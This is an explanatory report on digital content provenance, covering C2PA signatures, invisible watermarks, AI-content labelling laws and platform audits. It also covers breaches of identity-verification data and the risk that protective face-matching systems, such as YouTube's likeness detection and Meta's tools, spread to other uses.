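A digital signature needs two keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that anyone may see. In a toy version, which would be easy to break, the secret key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. Say that the cryptographic hash of the cook's episode is 9:

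- Signing: multiply seven 9s together to get 4,782,969, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 15. This is the signature.
- Checking: multiply three 15s together to get 3,375, divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 9. This matches the hash.

If someone altered the episode and its hash became 10, the check would still give 9, and the mismatch would reveal the change. Real keys are so long that nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

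The check proves only that someone with the secret key signed the file. A certificate connects the key to a product or organisation. An issuer signs the certificate, a higher authority may certify the issuer, and the viewer's software accepts the certificate if this chain of signatures leads to a name on a trust list. C2PA (2025) notes that this model has worked for decades elsewhere, including on the web.

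### From the cook's camera to a screenshot

If the cook films with a camera that supports the standard, her episode goes through these steps:

1. The camera computes a hash of the clip and writes short statements about it, such as the camera model and the time. The standard calls these assertions.
2. It lists the hashes of the clip and the assertions in a claim, and signs the claim. As C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines it, the assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which travels with the file.
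3. The cook trims the clip and brightens it. When she exports the episode, her editing program computes a new hash, lists the edits and signs a second manifest. It keeps the camera's manifest as a record of the source.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the episode's hash, checks the signatures and follows the certificates to the trust list. It can then show which camera captured the clip and which program edited it.

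The viewer still has to trust the editing program to list every edit. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a valid signature can't reveal events nobody recorded or show that the scene itself is true.

The first difficulty arises at upload, when a platform usually compresses the video. Compression changes the video's hash, so the cook's manifest no longer matches the version that viewers watch. The platform could check her credentials on arrival and sign a new manifest for the compressed copy, but it often drops them instead. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most ways of uploading a file strip its credentials, as do screenshots and re-encoding.

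Suppose a fan takes a screenshot of the cook holding a jar of honey, and the phone saves it as a new picture with no manifest. A scammer takes the same screenshot, replaces the honey with diet pills and posts the result, also with no manifest. A credential checker finds nothing in either picture, so it can't distinguish the genuine one from the fake. According to C2PA's own security guidance, the standard offers no protection against complete removal of a manifest.

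### Watermarks that can survive a screenshot

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when the attached data is lost. A simple kind uses a secret list that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random. The generator makes every +1 pixel one step brighter and every −1 pixel one step darker on a 255-step scale, a change nobody would notice. To look for the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its entry in the list and adds up the results.

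In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the total will usually fall within 100,000 of zero. The watermark adds about 1 million to that total, so a copy that has lost 70% of the pattern would still score about 300,000, which an unmarked picture would almost never reach by chance.

Google's SynthID uses neural networks instead of a fixed list. They are trained to place and read marks that survive common changes such as cropping and compression. If the scammer made the diet-pill video with a Google generator, SynthID could help show that it was synthetic even after someone recorded it from a screen.

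A watermark holds much less information than a manifest, but it can hold a short code for looking up a longer record. C2PA (2024) describes a browser that reads such a code and retrieves the missing credentials from the cloud. The cook's honey screenshot could regain its history this way if she had added a watermark before publishing and someone still kept the record online. TechYes (2026) reports that Google now lets people check a file for both SynthID and Content Credentials in one place.

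The two marks can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) considers pictures whose valid credentials conflict with an AI watermark they also carry. Such a conflict at least gives a moderator a concrete reason to investigate.

### Who signs and which platforms show it

Leica sold the first consumer camera that signs its pictures in October 2023. Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* reported that by August 2026 Nikon, Sony and Canon had also started to use C2PA, and that Google had been building it into its phone cameras since 2025. In October 2026 the UK government announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its publications.

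OpenAI and Google's Gemini attach C2PA data to the content they generate, while Meta AI uses a different metadata field to signal AI content. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, reports that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, evidently because those three platforms didn't read that field.

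Platforms are the weakest link. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. They correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

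| Platform | Share of AI items it labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

All except Instagram had improved since October. The results varied with the generator, the platform and even the device used for uploading.

These figures probably overstate how often platforms would label a scammer's video, since a scammer can strip the marks first or choose a generator that doesn't add any. The audits also looked at labels on synthetic media and didn't measure whether platforms show viewers that genuine videos are genuine, which is what the cook needs for her episodes. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

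### Signatures on false pictures

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the most thorough independent study of the standard, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the specifications and several programs that check credentials. They concluded that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

A photographer, Adam Horshack, showed how to make the Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have warned everyone not to trust the certificate. Months later, Adobe's checker still reported the image's signature as valid. Another approved checker reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

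C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect privacy. When a program asks an issuer about one certificate, it reveals that somebody is looking at a file signed with it. The researchers propose that programs download the issuer's whole list of revoked certificates instead. This discloses less, but the specifications forbid it, so the conflict between security and privacy looks needless.

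The team also replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and no checker detected the change because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Genuine files can also stop passing validation. Under C2PA's specification, software can keep validating a signature indefinitely if it comes with a trusted timestamp. Yet an image from an Arizona election office's pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed.

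These are faults in how the standard uses cryptography, and engineers can repair many of them. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but version 2.4, in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

In *Apple Reference Image*, Apple (2026) objects that existing systems sign a photo only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls that software can get a fake signed. In an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the image sensor instead signs the raw pixels itself. The phone adds two trusted times, one from before the photo and one from after it. It collects a new time every 15 minutes on average, so a viewer might learn that the photo was taken between 2.00 and 2.16. Apple's servers then turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it.

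A camera can't tell whether it is pointing at a kitchen or at a screen, so it can produce a genuine signed photo of a deepfake shown on a good monitor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published the design. The mode Apple describes is also for still photographs, so it wouldn't help the cook with her videos, and it launched with restrictions in China and the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026).

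### Marking duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that machines can detect it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Ball complains that even when a provider complies fully, a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because only a detector can read it.

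California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers generators with more than 1 million monthly users, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that its marking duties apply to images, video and audio but not text. Each violation carries a fine of up to $5,000. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) adds that large platforms and device makers will have duties in 2027 and 2028. Individuals can't sue under the act, so the cook would have to rely on state or local authorities if a generator failed to mark the diet-pill video. In August, lawmakers were already considering changes to the act.

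Both laws also require a public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. In tests that month, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. Later versions may do better, but each detector, like TikTok's, is built for its own company's output, so a person with one suspicious clip may have to try them all. Even detectors that work perfectly could find nothing if the scammer used a model with no watermark.

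### What a missing signature means

Missing credentials are stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine recordings have them. Suppose a viewer thinks a clip is as likely to be fake as real, and no fake has valid credentials. If 5% of genuine clips still have their credentials when they reach viewers, the absence of credentials raises the chance that the clip is fake only from 50% to 51%. If 95% of genuine clips had them, the chance would rise to 95%. Because so many platforms strip credentials, 5% seems much closer to current conditions.

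The transition could also hurt people who can't sign their recordings. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA data can itself lower trust in a recording. A witness with an old phone may have the only footage of a police beating, and an official could dismiss it because it is unsigned.

The cook can do better than the average because she controls her channel. She could sign every episode and tell viewers that anything unsigned isn't hers. This would help a careful viewer who looks up the original, but probably not one who sees a diet-pill advertisement between two other videos and buys the pills.

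A signature also doesn't show consent. If a man secretly films his partner and posts the video, a valid signature confirms that the recording is real, which may make it more damaging to her. An AI watermark doesn't show that consent is missing, either.

The main limitation of provenance is that it doesn't help people find deepfakes of themselves. It can help show that the diet-pill video is synthetic, which would support the cook's removal request, but she has to find the video first.

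### What a signature reveals about its author

A signing camera avoids collecting faces, but its manifests may record other personal data, including who made a video, on which device, where and when. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require editing software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. The software's signing system could expose her even though she never used AI.

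To limit this risk, C2PA has left personal identity out of its core specification since version 2.0 in January 2024, and a separate group maintains an optional identity assertion (Quinn, 2025). A basic credential therefore identifies the camera or program, not the person using it. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* cautions that a product can override the standard's privacy guidance.

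An author can also remove, or redact, a single assertion, because the camera signs a list of the assertions' hashes. If the cook deletes the assertion that gives her home's location, the remaining assertions still pass the check, and a new manifest records that she removed something. The camera should mix random data into each assertion before hashing it. Otherwise someone could hash a list of likely addresses and see which one matches the deleted assertion's hash.

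On the Pixel 10 Pro, Google left the location outside the part of the file that the signature protects, so that owners could delete it. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that this lets anyone insert a false location without invalidating the signature. They recommend handling deletions with extra signatures, which would protect the author's privacy without letting others alter the record.

The cook has the opposite need from the filmmaker. A credential that names only her camera is nearly useless to her, because the scammer can buy the same model. She needs an identity assertion, and a company has to vouch for it. If the company asks for a passport and a selfie, she again has to give a stranger her face and identity document, though only for a single check. It could instead confirm that she controls her channel or website, which takes no biometric data and is probably all her viewers need.

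Pseudonymous signing lets people build a reputation without giving their name. An anonymous reporter could sign every video with the same key, so viewers would know that the videos came from one source. But a single mistake that linked the key to the reporter would identify them as the author of every video. Using a new key for each video prevents this, but it also prevents the reporter from building a reputation. The certificate issuer may still know who received each key, and a court could order it to disclose this.

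Apple's design hides from outsiders which photos came from the same sensor, because Apple's signing service signs every finished photo in place of the phone. In *Apple Reference Image*, Tsai (2026) quotes the company's aim of avoiding "even implicit public association" between such photos. Apple can still revoke one photo, or all those from one sensor, without naming the photographer. Developers objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

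A zero-knowledge proof could reduce that dependence. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For instance, a woman can prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would guess right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Repeated correct answers therefore convince him that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is which colour.

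A zero-knowledge proof could show that the key used to sign a recording belongs to an accredited journalist without revealing which one. It could also help with honest edits. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that photo editors routinely crop pictures and adjust exposure, which changes a file's hash without making the picture false. A newspaper could prove that a published photo is a crop of a signed original without revealing a bystander's face in the part that was cropped out.

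Producing a proof is difficult because it takes far more computing than making the edit. One minute of high-definition video at 30 frames a second contains about 3.7 billion pixels, and a proof about an edit to the whole picture has to account for all of them. Single photographs are a much more realistic place to start than the cook's half-hour episodes.

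## What breaches have exposed and what enrolment adds

A thief could copy a store of face templates in minutes. A typical template has 512 numbers and, at 4 bytes per number, takes up about 2 kilobytes, so templates for a million people fit in about 2 gigabytes. Copying them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take less than three minutes. If a selfie video takes up 10 megabytes, a million of them come to 10 terabytes, which would take about nine days to copy over the same connection. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that lasts nine days, but it could easily miss one that lasts three minutes.

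The most comparable breaches hit companies that collect similar material for job interviews, age checks and bank accounts. None of these companies is a likeness-detection service. Such services are so new that even the absence of breaches so far would be weak evidence that enrolment is safe. YouTube, for example, opened its tool to all adult creators only in May 2026.

### Interview videos at Mercor

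Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. An AI system interviews them on video, so Mercor holds recordings of their faces and voices, much as a likeness service does.

The intruder got in through LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted code in the tool to steal login credentials from anyone who installed it. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor told its experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

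What the intruder took is much less certain. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company, sets out the plaintiffs' allegation that about 4 terabytes were stolen, including facial biometrics and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, also claimed to have up to 4 terabytes. It published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The amount is plausible, since copying 4 terabytes at 100 megabits a second would take under four days and the intruder had about a week.

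Mercor (2026) announced in June that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Neither that announcement nor the published copy of the letter states whether the data included faces, voices or identity documents. The letter has a blank for each recipient's list of affected data. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor has dismissed the lawsuits' claims as speculative.

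The two sides may disagree less about the number of victims than it seems. An early lawsuit put the number at more than 40,000, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That is a great many people, but it would be a little under 1% of five million, so a company could fairly call them a limited subset.

If the plaintiffs are right about the videos and documents, protected templates would have done little for these people. Ordinary encryption might not have helped either, because an intruder with an employee's credentials can usually open whatever the employee can.

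### Identity photographs at Discord's vendor

Discord, a chat platform, used software to estimate some users' ages from their faces. Users who disagreed with the estimate could appeal by sending a photo of their government ID, which an outside vendor reviewed. In 2025 an intruder obtained data from that appeals process. Discord said that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their IDs exposed.

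Biometric Update's *Discord partner’s manual age verification data breach includes selfies* reports that the hackers claimed to have far more data, covering 5.5 million users and including up to 2 million identity documents and some face photos. Discord disputed the size. It is also unclear how the intruder got in. The gaming site TheGamer identified Zendesk as Discord's support provider, but Zendesk denied being hacked.

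Biometric Update points out that no age-check law required anyone to keep these photos. They existed because automated checks sometimes fail and a person has to step in. Likeness services have the same problem. A creator whose verification fails on YouTube might reasonably attach another copy of her passport to a message asking for help, and that copy could stay in the support inbox even if the company guards its main database well.

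### The database that IDMerit disputes

IDMerit sells identity checks to financial companies. In November 2025, investigators from the news site Cybernews found a passwordless database that they linked to IDMerit. Bîzgă (2026), in *Data leak at digital identity verification provider exposes 1 billion records*, notes that anyone who knew where to look could have read it without breaking in.

The billion or so sensitive records reportedly contained names, birth dates, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and national identity numbers. Cybernews did not list faces or face templates among the fields. The size of the database fits that list, since a terabyte divided among a billion records leaves about 1 kilobyte for each, enough for a few lines of text but only half a face template.

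In Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*, IDMerit said that it doesn't store customer data, that ports at independent data suppliers "could have been open", and that those suppliers found no breach. It also said that the people who reported the problem demanded money for their report. Cybernews replied that it learned of the request only after publishing, and that its own team had confirmed the findings.

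The database was reportedly exposed, but there is no public evidence that criminals copied it. The incident provides little evidence about the safety of face data, but it does show how hard it can be for a customer to learn who holds her data. She knows which bank she uses, but probably not which company checks identities for it, let alone who that company's suppliers are.

### Licence scans on sale

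A larger incident came to light in September 2026, when KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences. He found nine, and all nine people had travelled on or near the dates stamped on their scans.

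The scans were traced to IDScan.net, whose equipment checks licences for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. The company confirmed a breach and said the data may include names and licence numbers (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). A later filing put the number of people affected at 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). Repeat scans of the same licence could explain some of the difference between 13 million people and 153 million records, but explaining all of it would require almost 12 scans per person on average.

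The sellers claimed to have been copying new data for over a year, and Krebs saw their total grow by nearly 400,000 licences in about a day. If the claim is true, prompt deletion would have protected only the people whose data was deleted before the copying began. Suppose a likeness service enrols 10,000 people a day and deletes each identity document after 30 days. It never holds more than 300,000 documents, but an intruder who stayed for a year could copy those and another 3.65 million as they arrived.

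### What 88 incidents can show

*88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a compilation published in August 2026 by Mysterium VPN, which sells software for private browsing. The company counted 88 cases since 2011 in which someone breached, exposed or sold data collected to verify identity or age. In 41 of them, the data included identity scans, verification selfies, fingerprints or biometric templates.

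Of the 41, Tea, a safety app for women, seems especially close to likeness enrolment. It asked users for selfies to verify them and left the pictures in open storage, and they later appeared on the forum 4chan. AU10TIX, also in the compilation, checks documents and live face video for large platforms. It left administrator credentials exposed for more than a year. 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* reported that the researcher who found the problem did not distribute the data.

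The compilation is good evidence that many kinds of companies lose this material. It can't show how likely any one company is to lose it, because Mysterium VPN counted failures but not the services that collected documents for years without an incident. Thirty-seven of the cases date from January 2024 or later, or about 14 a year, compared with about 4 a year before that. Identity checks spread quickly over the same period, so the risk at each company may not have risen.

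The totals also mix incidents of very different seriousness. Sumsub, another identity checker on the list, had an intruder in its support system for about 18 months before it noticed. But according to Sumsub's statement, relayed by the vendor Zyphe, the intruder reached names and some contact details and did not access biometrics or document images. Mysterium VPN counts 2.15 billion records that companies or researchers have confirmed. If that includes the billion that Cybernews attributed to IDMerit, nearly half of the total comes from one disputed incident.

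The compiler, Zukas, also has a commercial interest as a writer for Mysterium VPN who advises readers to "use a reliable VPN where you can" instead of uploading identity documents. This is a reason to check each case individually, and several are well supported without relying on Mysterium VPN.

The cryptocurrency advocate Peter Van Valkenburgh concluded from the licence scans that every company that demands a scan creates another store of data that could be stolen (Torpey, 2026, *Identity Verification Is Broken*). Someone who enrols with YouTube, TikTok and a monitoring firm therefore has data in three stores, and whether her face leaks may depend on the least careful of the three companies.

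### What a thief could do with each item

The value of a stolen face depends a great deal on what the company stored beside it.

| What the thief has | What it makes possible | What the thief still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A template | Finding the person in other photos and videos; sometimes rebuilding a likeness | A name, and a compatible recognition model |
| A selfie video | Making new fakes; computing a template with any model | A name, unless a face search supplies one |
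| A selfie video, a name and an identity document | All of the above, and posing as the person to a bank or phone company | A way past checks for a live person |

The last row describes a worse loss than the other two combined. When someone opens a bank account online, the bank typically compares a live face with the photo on a document, so a thief needs both the document and a video to present as the live face. Someone who steals both from a likeness service also knows they match, because the service has already checked.

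Criminals want stolen identity documents. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth's Driver's Licence Listed for $100 on Dark Web* (2026) gives the asking price for a scan of the US defence secretary's licence, though a famous official's licence is a poor guide to what an ordinary person's would sell for. Criminals also buy forgeries. The U.S. Attorney’s Office, District of New Mexico's *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* describes VerifTools, a shop that sold counterfeits good enough to get past identity checks. A buyer who can get a convincing forgery has less need of a genuine stolen document, which limits what a breach adds to this kind of fraud.

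A million stolen templates with names attached would also amount to a face recognition database that fits on a phone. Someone who had it and the right model could photograph a stranger in a café and learn her legal name. Larry Baldwin, an intelligence researcher at the security firm Cybera, raised a related concern about the licence scans with KrebsOnSecurity. People fleeing domestic violence can change their names and addresses, but they can't change their faces enough to fool modern matching software.

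YouTube reduces some of these risks by storing identity-document details separately from face data and legal names, so a thief who copied only the faces and names would not get the document details. The separation protects people less if the same stolen credentials would open both systems.

### Predicted fraud and documented fraud

Within weeks of the Mercor breach, Ben Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender, predicted that attacks using the data would "undoubtedly happen" in "the coming weeks and months". He was quoted in Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in warning of such attacks.

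In late June, Mercor said it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. The statement came only three months after the theft, and a face stays useful to a thief for years. Mercor also has no obvious way of detecting a fraud against somebody's bank.

The public accounts of these breaches describe the sale of identity scans and, in Tea's case, the posting of women's selfies on a forum, but no fraud committed with a leaked face or voice. The deepfake call that cost Arup $25 million shows that fraud with fake faces can be extremely profitable, but it does not show that fraudsters need leaked data to make the fakes.

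Fraud that uses leaked voice samples would be hard to document even if it were common. A father who hears his daughter's cloned voice on the phone can't tell whether the sample came from the Mercor breach or from her Instagram account, and neither can the police unless they catch the caller. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that such fraud is rare, and it is also a reason to distrust any estimate of the losses.

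### Faces that are already public

Defenders of enrolment have a strong reply, which is that a creator's face and voice are already online, so a thief can download them without breaking into anything. The digital rights group EFF thinks most people can assume that their phone numbers, addresses and US social security numbers are already available somewhere online, and it singles out breaches that reveal something new. It is useful to judge enrolment the same way, by what it puts at risk that was not at risk before.

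The reply is right about a film star's face and voice. Anyone can make a template from a trailer, and a forger has thousands of hours of better footage than a selfie video. But a driving licence used as the identity document usually shows a home address, which the star may have spent a lot of money keeping private.

The cook is in much the same position. If her channel has 300 hours of video, a 30-second selfie video adds 1/36,000 to the footage a forger already has. But suppose she had started the channel under an invented name because a former partner was looking for her. Her face and her legal name would each be public, but nothing public would connect the two. Google may already know her legal name from paying her, but enrolment would put it next to a template of her face in YouTube's likeness store.

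The reply is much weaker for a teacher with twenty photos online and no public recording of her voice. The selfie video may be the first good footage of her that a stranger could steal, and a voice sample, if the service takes one, may be the first clear recording of her speech. Even so, the person most likely to make a sexual deepfake of her is probably someone who knows her, who needs only an ordinary photo. A breach mainly exposes her to strangers who would otherwise never have heard of her.

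Publicly available faces are also scattered. Someone who wanted a million of them with correct names would have to find each person, tell apart people who share a name and discard bad pictures. A likeness service has already done this work and checked the results against government documents. Its list of members, like the match log, exists only because of the service, and it identifies people who fear deepfakes or have already suffered from them.

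How long a service keeps the data matters as much as what it keeps. Suppose, for illustration, that a likeness store has a 1% chance of a serious breach each year. A teacher who enrols and never signs in again would face a risk of about 3% before YouTube's three-year limit runs out. If she kept signing in for twenty years, restarting the limit each time, her risk would be about 18%. She could lower it by withdrawing once a scare had passed, although YouTube can't delete a copy someone has already stolen.

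## Whether protective face matching spreads to other uses

A store of faces can do harm even if nobody steals it, because the company that holds it may find another use for it. Function creep is the spread of data or a system from its first purpose to others, whereas ordinary growth applies the same purpose to more people or material. YouTube's tool went from a few invited stars to every adult in a little over a year, but it searches for a newly enrolled teacher for the same reason it searches for MrBeast. Meta first checked faces in suspicious ads and later in accounts that impersonate public figures, and both searches look for scammers. It would be function creep if YouTube used an enrolled user's face template to choose which ads she sees, or told the police which strangers' videos she appears in.

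New uses become more tempting as more people enrol. The police have little use for templates of a few hundred famous creators, but templates and verified legal names for tens of millions of ordinary adults would help them identify people in a great deal of footage. A platform that already scans every new upload could also add more people to the search with little extra work.

Some function creep is harmless. Public figures uploaded profile photos so that people could see them, and Meta now helps protect these figures by using the photos to recognise their faces in scam ads. In the UK and EU, public figures have to opt in first, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024). YouTube has considered letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness. The cook enrolled to get fakes removed, but she might happily agree to this new use if YouTube asked her first.

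### Faces that match nobody

YouTube scans every face in new uploads, including children's, but denies that it performs facial recognition on everyone. It says its tool "can't" identify people who haven't enrolled.

This disagreement is partly about the word "can't", which is true of the tool as YouTube describes it but not of the recognition model inside it. If a boy walks through the background of one of the cook's videos, the software processes his face the same way it processes hers. He stays anonymous only because none of the templates is his. If someone added his template, the same software could find him in the next video he appeared in.

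A test of Meta's software shows how small that step can be. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, Buchodi (2026) examined the phone app for Meta's camera glasses and found an unused face recognition system. When its list of known people was empty, the system found no match for a photo of the philosopher Michel Foucault. After Buchodi loaded a single template and changed nothing else, the phone displayed "Recognized Michel Foucault". Buchodi had to start the system by hand and could not show that it was active for ordinary users.

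When a face matched nobody, the app saved a cropped picture of it and a template of 2,048 numbers, about 8 kilobytes, which stayed on the phone after a restart. Anyone who later learned the person's name could attach it to the saved face.

YouTube says it keeps no such data, though storage costs would not prevent it. At 2 kilobytes per face, the features of 10 million faces a day would take up 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard drive. Discarding the features leaves no template of the boy's face for a thief to copy. It does less to restrain YouTube, which still has the video and could compute his features again.

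### Meta's changes of course

Facebook introduced automatic recognition of people in photos in 2010. In November 2021 the company, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down the system and delete the templates of more than 1 billion people, according to PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021). It did not promise to give up the technology, and limited uses would continue, according to AI Business' *Facebook to shut down primary facial recognition system* (2021). *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who observed that the company was keeping its recognition model, DeepFace. The company could use that model to make new templates from people's photos.

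Meta returned to face recognition in October 2024 to find scam ads. A year later, the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures, about one for every 2,000 of the billion people in the old system. Meta promised not to use the facial data it takes from ads for any other purpose. It reports that users' complaints about celebrity scam ads, as a share of all ad views, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025, though it had introduced other measures too.

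The plan for the glasses was much broader. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on Name Tag, a feature that would let wearers identify people they met. TechCentral.ie's *Meta plans facial recognition feature for smart glasses* (2026) reports that one option was to use existing connections on Facebook or Instagram. Oman Observer's reprint of the Times story, *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*, quotes an internal memo in favour of launching while likely critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns". The US privacy group EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities to block the plan.

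*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code had been in the app since January and had reached 50 million phones. WIRED reported the discovery in June. EFF confirmed it by examining the app, then found that an update on 5 June had removed nearly all of the code. Meta said it had made no final decision about the feature and that the timing of the removal was unrelated to WIRED's report.

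In October, US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey called Meta's glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" and gave the company until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Their inquiry mainly concerns allegations that the glasses record people without consent, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

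Meta's case shows that a company can run a narrow protective search while preparing a far more intrusive one, and that its decision to stop using face recognition may last only three years. None of these accounts shows that Meta moved templates from its scam search to its glasses, so this is not a case of enrolment data changing purpose. The case also shows a limit of on-device matching. Keeping templates on a phone protects the phone's owner when the software searches for her own face, but the glasses would have used their owner's phone to recognise other people.

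### Public photos, identity selfies and phone numbers

Clearview AI turned photos that people had posted for other reasons into a search engine for faces. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* that the company copies pictures from public websites and computes a template from each face. Someone who submits a photo gets back other photos of the person in it, with links to the pages where Clearview found them. ID.me, which checks identities for government agencies, distinguished its own work from Clearview's in *IDme Statement for the Record*, describing Clearview's product as a tool designed to let police photograph someone and learn who they are.

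Clearview's face search is function creep in the strict sense, since a holiday picture posted for friends can end up in a police search. But nobody enrolled with Clearview, and it did not start as a protective service. Its resemblance to YouTube's likeness detection is technical. YouTube already hosts the kind of material that Clearview had to collect, and has software that compares the faces in it. YouTube would have to start keeping the features it now discards before it could take a stranger's photo and quickly find every video showing that person.

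Undoing such a collection is hard. A proposed settlement would have given people in Clearview's database a payment equivalent to 23% of the company, so they would have gained if its business prospered. It didn't order the company to change what it does. In July 2026 a US appeals court overturned the settlement's approval because people outside four favoured states lacked their own representative. The judges also held that a settlement can be fair without an order to change the company's conduct.

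ID.me is a closer precedent, because people gave it selfies to prove who they were. On 24 January 2022 it announced that it did not use one-to-many matching, which it called "more complex and problematic". Two days later, a report on leaked company messages contradicted this. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, then acknowledged that the company ran such a check on some selfies to catch identity thieves, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2022). A likeness service might want the same check to catch a stalker enrolling several victims. The objection to ID.me's conduct is that people who thought they were taking a one-to-one test learned about the wider search from a leak. Entrust, another identity checker, states openly that it may use face data to check whether it has verified someone before.

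In the best-known case of security data being reused for advertising, Twitter collected phone numbers and email addresses to protect accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle the US government's case. Faces are less useful for ad targeting, because advertisers often have their customers' phone numbers but rarely have their face templates. The case is still a warning about promises to limit how data is used, since users could not see that Twitter was breaking its promise.

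### What governments can ask for

A court can order a company to hand over the data it holds, even if the company never looks for a new use for it. Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* allows the identity-checking company to disclose face data under a warrant or subpoena. Jumio's *Law Enforcement* requires valid legal process, and Yoti says it may keep data for longer after a valid police request. ID.me's policy (2022) was looser because it also allowed the company to share biometric data to cooperate with police, which could cover a request that no judge had approved.

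Such policies don't show how often police ask. EPIC claimed in comments to the ICO that government bodies regularly pay for access to private biometric systems or request data informally, but it gave no examples.

A Facebook search warrant published by the ACLU of D.C. (2017) suggests what a demand for a match log might look like. It covered everything the account's owner had uploaded and every photo and video in which another user had tagged the owner. Tags, like a match log, show where someone appears in other people's material, but the log would usually reveal more because people tag only some of their photos.

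Judges have narrowed such demands. After a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, one judge excluded photos that other people had uploaded, even those tagging the suspect, according to a Midpage case summary. The ACLU of D.C. reports that in a dispute over three other accounts, a court cut the period for photos from 101 days to 21. It also made Facebook remove identifying details of third parties, including about 6,000 people who had liked or followed one page. These limits help, but they depend on a judge examining the request. If the cook's results were encrypted so that only her phone could read them, YouTube would have much less to hand over.

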